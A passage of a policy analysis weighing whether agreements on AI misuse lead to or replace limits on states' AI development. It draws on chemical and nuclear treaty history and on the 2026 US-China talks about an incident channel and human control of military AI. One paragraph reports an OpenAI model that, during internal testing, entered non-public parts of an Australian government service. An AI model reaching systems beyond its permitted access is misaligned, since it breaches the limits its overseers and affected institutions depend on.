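| Officials' arguments | The agreement proves that the rival can cooperate | The agreement proves that nothing more is necessary |
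| Checks | Tools for watching customers are extended to developers | States go on reporting on themselves |

When a limit on states follows another agreement, that does not necessarily mean the first led to the second, because the same event can cause both. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The hotline may have helped a little to bring about the ban, but the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened both governments the previous October, better explains both agreements.

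### The Australia Group and the chemical weapons ban

The Australia Group is an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began after UN investigators found in 1984 that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used against Iranian soldiers. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade, including from Western companies. Several governments then began to require export licences for such chemicals, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. In June 1985 Australia brought 15 countries and the European Commission together in Brussels to make their controls more alike.

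The group has no treaty or inspectors. Its members agree on common lists, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. By the early 1990s the lists included equipment and biological agents as well as chemicals. The controls at first mainly targeted governments like Iraq's, and the group made terrorism an explicit concern only in 2002. Its work is therefore closer to non-proliferation among states than to a pure misuse rule.

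Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, a general ban on chemical weapons, in 1992, seven years after the group first met. So the export controls did not satisfy governments enough to make them give up on the ban, contrary to what a strong version of the substitute hypothesis would predict.

There is less evidence that the group helped bring about the ban. Talks on a ban were already under way when the group began, and the United States had presented its draft a year earlier. The Soviet Union was not a member, so the group cannot have built trust between the two countries with the largest stockpiles. The end of the Cold War and the weapons' declining military value explain the ban much better.

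Working contacts made through the group may have helped somewhat in reaching a ban. Australia chaired the group, hosted the 1989 conference where the chemical industry backed a ban, and offered a complete compromise text in March 1992, when the negotiations were close to stalling. Its officials had spent years discussing the same chemicals with other governments and companies. But Australia also wanted a ban for its own reasons, and might have done all this without the group.

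The group also made the treaty harder to negotiate. Many developing countries saw it as a cartel that denied them useful chemicals, and they wanted it dissolved once its members had a treaty to rely on. In August 1992 its members promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the convention. The promise helped settle the text, but the group still exists and now has 42 member countries and the European Union. India, a former critic, joined in 2018. Countries raised the same grievance in the talks on biological weapons, where the United States refused to dissolve such groups.

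An AI version of the Australia Group could cause the same resentment. If the United States and its allies agreed among themselves which countries' companies could use their strongest models, the countries left out would probably demand an end to the arrangement as a condition of joining a wider treaty. A misuse agreement that included China from the beginning would avoid the worst of this resentment. It would also create contacts between the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most for a development limit. The Australia Group could not create equivalent contacts for chemical weapons.

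### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

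The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much more precise about the duties of states without nuclear weapons than about those of states with them. Article III required the original non-nuclear members to start negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty taking effect and to bring them into force within 18 months of starting. Article VI says only that the arms race should end "at an early date". It sets no deadline for disarmament, no limit on warheads and no requirement for inspections. During the negotiations, several non-aligned countries had asked for specific steps such as a test ban, but the superpowers agreed only to negotiate.

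The states without nuclear weapons also gave up their best means of pressure, which was the decision on whether to extend the treaty after its first 25 years. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, partly in exchange for a promise to complete a test ban treaty by the following year. Governments finished that treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect. In 2017 many of the states without nuclear weapons negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined.

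The record of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like strong support for the substitute hypothesis. More than half a century later, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not fulfilled their disarmament promise, and they can cite the treaty as recognition of their status. The world had a little under 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026.

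Most limits on AI are closer to the treaties that limited the superpowers' missiles than to abolition. A cap on training, for example, would let states keep the AI they have and restrict how much further they go. The missile treaties came quite soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the day that treaty opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed to discuss limiting their own strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969, and the first agreements followed in 1972.

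The two superpowers wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and put forward identical drafts in 1967. They cooperated on restraining other countries before they agreed to restrain each other in 1972, as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to the 1972 agreements, because other conditions also favoured them. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up in missiles, both countries had satellites that could count them, and both wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. The 1972 agreements also left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, which they did.

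The nuclear inspectors also once helped verify disarmament. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then checked the country's records and nuclear material to confirm that the programme had ended, using methods it had developed for countries that promised not to build a bomb. South Africa had decided to disarm for its own reasons, not because of the inspections.

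The nuclear case suggests that misuse agreements can lead to caps on states' arsenals but tend to replace abolition. It also suggests that the order of duties matters. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, weaker states first accepted obligations with deadlines, and stronger states promised to negotiate later. If other countries agree to police AI misuse in return for a vague promise that the United States and China will discuss limits, they may still be waiting for those limits decades from now.

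### The American and Chinese talks of May 2026

The US-China talks of 2026, which began with misuse, are the closest thing to a direct test for AI, though a very short one. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that on 14 May, during the summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. Officials were alarmed that criminals or terrorists might use Anthropic's Mythos model to disrupt the financial system.

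Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol's rules and then roll them out to the world. A Chinese official could easily have heard this as a plan to make China adopt American standards, even though the stated target was terrorists.

The summit ended without a signed document on AI. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, President Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two governments had not said publicly what these guardrails would cover. Officials were considering a regular dialogue on AI risk, but had no schedule or working group for it.

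The most detailed checks that week were on chips. The Next Web reports that Washington had just cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, on condition that the buyers certified they would not use them for military purposes and that a US-based laboratory verified each shipment. The United States set these conditions in an export licence, so they are better evidence of what Washington wanted to check than of what Beijing would accept.

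### September's dialogue and incident channel

By September the agenda had widened. On 20 September, four days before the presidents met, Chinese and American officials held trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, at the end of its account of the talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes how the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

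The two governments then published nearly identical accounts of what their presidents had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same dialogue and channel. Neither agreement mentions non-state actors or the protocol that Bessent had announced in May.

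In the meeting, Xi Jinping did say that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. This was his own statement, not a joint commitment, but it shows that Beijing had not rejected misuse as a subject.

The Chinese list also reports that Chinese and US police had jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had arrested dozens of suspects. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. The drug cooperation is not a very encouraging precedent for wider limits. China suspended it in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed it after the two presidents met in November 2023. A misuse agreement on AI could be just as easy to suspend during an unrelated dispute.

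Bessent later described the incident channel as a way for either government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. It would therefore cover an American company's mistake as well as an attack by a gang. A government that used it honestly would have to reveal an embarrassing failure to its main rival. This moves the talks some way from misuse towards loss of control, though neither government has to limit anything.

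Nobody has explained when a government should use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would report. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that by mid-November the two governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

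In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers into a government system. American officials could have used the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident, but they would say the same about a failed spying operation. The explanation would be more convincing if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence would accompany an alert.

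A government may also refuse to use a communication channel in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

### What the two sides said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them.

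Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding about military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records that he described it in more than one way. In one version, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

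The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a single target or a missile defence system reacting within seconds. The second might cover only the decision to start an attack. Machines could then choose every target themselves, and an army could keep the commitment without changing much of what it does.

The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Official summaries leave out a great deal, so Bessent may still be right, but one government's description in a television interview is weak evidence of what the other thinks it has promised.

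| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Misuse by non-state actors | A protocol, according to Bessent in May; absent from September's agreement | Xi proposed guarding against misuse together; absent from September's agreement |
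| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods | Not in September's summary |
| Human control | People involved in military decisions, or in major ones | AI always under human control, with no mention of armies |

If an incident channel has "super intelligence" in its name, an American official could argue that it doesn't cover an accident with a modest model. But the White House seems to use the term for AI in general, so the name is more likely to cause confusion than a serious dispute.

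Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a missile that an officer launches after two seconds' thought looks the same from outside as one that a computer launches alone. Inspectors would need records from military command systems, which are among the last things either country would show the other. The understanding restrains states on paper, but it requires them to give up almost no secrecy and perhaps little freedom of action.

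The Shenzhen statement also has an older source than the talks on misuse. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement extends that idea to other military action, so it could have come about without any discussion of terrorists.

### Whether the promised exchange and protocol happened

It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting mentions a session. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could say that this was the exchange. But the two leaders also had Taiwan and trade on their agenda, and their conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting of people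 who test AI models.

Neither government appears to have published the misuse protocol or said that officials have agreed on a text. They may be working on it quietly, since police and intelligence services have good reasons not to publicise how they share information. But this supposedly easy agreement was announced first and has still not appeared, while a statement about the two countries' own armies has. This counts against the asymmetry claim, though less than it seems to, because the statement about armies requires so little.

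The Shenzhen summit produced nothing firmer on other weapons. The two presidents also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they issued a declaration including dialogue on nuclear risks. They made no new agreement on advanced technology. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Governments can evidently issue vague declarations while tightening restrictions on each other, so a friendly summit is not much evidence that limits on states' AI development are coming.

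### Technical exchange, confidence-building or constraints

Analysts disagree about what the two governments should attempt next. MacCarthy and Schonander favour technical exchange only, because they think even shared norms would require more trust than exists. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sharing such information would be easy to start and stop, and it could improve the tests that a later limit would depend on. However, a detailed test for dangerous hacking ability may reveal which attacks a country has worked out.

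Lonergan, another participant in the debate, recommends confidence-building steps, which make each side's behaviour easier to predict without limiting it. The incident channel is one example. Christopher LaRoche has pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the channel lacks agreed criteria for sending an alert. It would work better with them, because without them one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

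Triolo would add red lines and plans for managing a crisis. Red lines state what neither side should do, so they commit governments to more than exchanging information does. The understanding on military decisions resembles a red line, but it has no agreed wording and nobody can see when a government crosses it. A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command systems might be more useful, since the victim might notice an attack.

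McGuire goes furthest of the four and supports modest constraints on both countries. A mild constraint would be to require notice of very large training runs, and a stronger one would be to cap training runs far above their current size. Neither government has publicly proposed such a constraint to the other.

The case for confidence-building and modest constraints is that small commitments can create the trust that MacCarthy and Schonander want first. Europe in the late Cold War offers some support for this view. In 1975, 35 countries agreed in Helsinki to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops, a political promise with no inspections. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted a few inspections a year that the host could not refuse. A treaty limiting tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe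 followed in 1990.

This is the best historical example of a stepping stone, because each agreement extended the previous one and officials could learn from using it. But it took 15 years and depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev. The first step was also about the states' own armies, not terrorists, so the example supports starting with small limits on states more than starting with misuse.

The American government seems determined not to let the talks grow in this way. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Kratsios apparently believed that even a modest dialogue could lead there. A government that thinks this way may refuse even harmless first steps, so presenting a misuse agreement as the beginning of something larger could make the agreement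 harder to reach.

### Agreements in stages, and how they end

Governments can try to guard against a first step becoming the last one by agreeing on later steps in advance. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, also propose a staged plan for getting there. Earlier estimates of how soon different checks could be ready suggest one possible order for stages of this kind:

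1. Governments report serious incidents and give notice of very large training runs.
2. They register their AI chips, and inspectors count them. This could be ready in less than a year.
3. They accept a high cap on training, with checks on what large data centres are computing. Several of the methods would take one to three years.
4. They lower the cap as the checks improve.

A misuse agreement could include the first two stages, because incident reports would reveal criminal attacks and a register would help to catch smugglers. Governments could then move to the third stage without building a new system. They could also stop after the second stage, as the substitute hypothesis predicts, and still have an effective anti-smuggling scheme.

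Waiting is more costly for AI than it was for warheads. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes less strict every year that nobody lowers it. After three years, a run of that size would achieve what had originally taken 27 times as much:

10²⁶ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year just to hold AI abilities where they were. At that rate, fifteen years of confidence-building, as in Europe, would be far too slow. So even if misuse agreements lead to limits, the limits may come too late.

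Exit conditions can help a staged agreement, but the term has two meanings. It can mean a condition for leaving the agreement. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea invoked this clause in 2003. The term can also mean a condition for ending a limit that is no longer necessary, such as when researchers can show that more capable systems would stay under control.

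A leading state might accept a temporary cap more readily if it knew what would end it, but the tests needed to show that the condition has been met are not yet reliable. A vague condition would let each government claim that it has been met as soon as the cap becomes inconvenient. A strict one could keep the cap in place indefinitely, and the leading state would treat it as permanent when deciding whether to sign. An independent panel could decide when the cap ends, but that would give outsiders authority over both countries' most important projects.

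An expiry date could also press governments to move to the next stage. A misuse agreement might lapse after three years unless its members had begun negotiating a development limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the weakness of this idea. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have threatened to let the treaty lapse, but most valued its protection against nuclear-armed neighbours, so the threat was not very credible. Countries that want limits on AI will also want protection from terrorists, so they may do better to ask for duties with deadlines for the United States and China at the start, before they have given anything in return.

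### Which hypothesis the talks favour

The talks of 2026 slightly favour the stepping-stone hypothesis. In six months the subject widened from terrorists to AI's risks in general, then to incidents involving each country's own models and the behaviour of its armed forces. If the substitute hypothesis were correct, states would probably reach a misuse agreement and their officials would then call it sufficient. Trump and Kratsios have opposed regulation because they think it would hold back innovation or lead to global governance, and neither has argued that an agreement on terrorists makes regulation unnecessary.

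The evidence is very weak, however, because no misuse agreement exists yet that could lead to limits on states or replace them. A simpler explanation fits the year's events at least as well. At each summit, the two governments wanted to announce something about AI and chose whatever required them to give up the least. This explains the vague wording, the missing protocol and the lack of checks without assuming that one step caused the next.

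The way the talks widened should change people's minds only a little, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks misuse agreements are equally likely to lead to limits on states or to replace them. They give the talks a 40% chance of widening like this if the agreements lead to limits, and a 30% chance if the agreements replace them. The probability that the agreements lead to limits then rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. It stays at 50% if the governments' search for easy announcements made the talks equally likely to widen in either case.

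Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published list of incidents that each side must report would be better evidence that misuse agreements lead to limits on states than another statement of principle would be, especially if the list included a developer losing control of its own model. If the two governments published a misuse protocol and then let the dialogue lapse, that would support the hypothesis that misuse agreements replace such limits.
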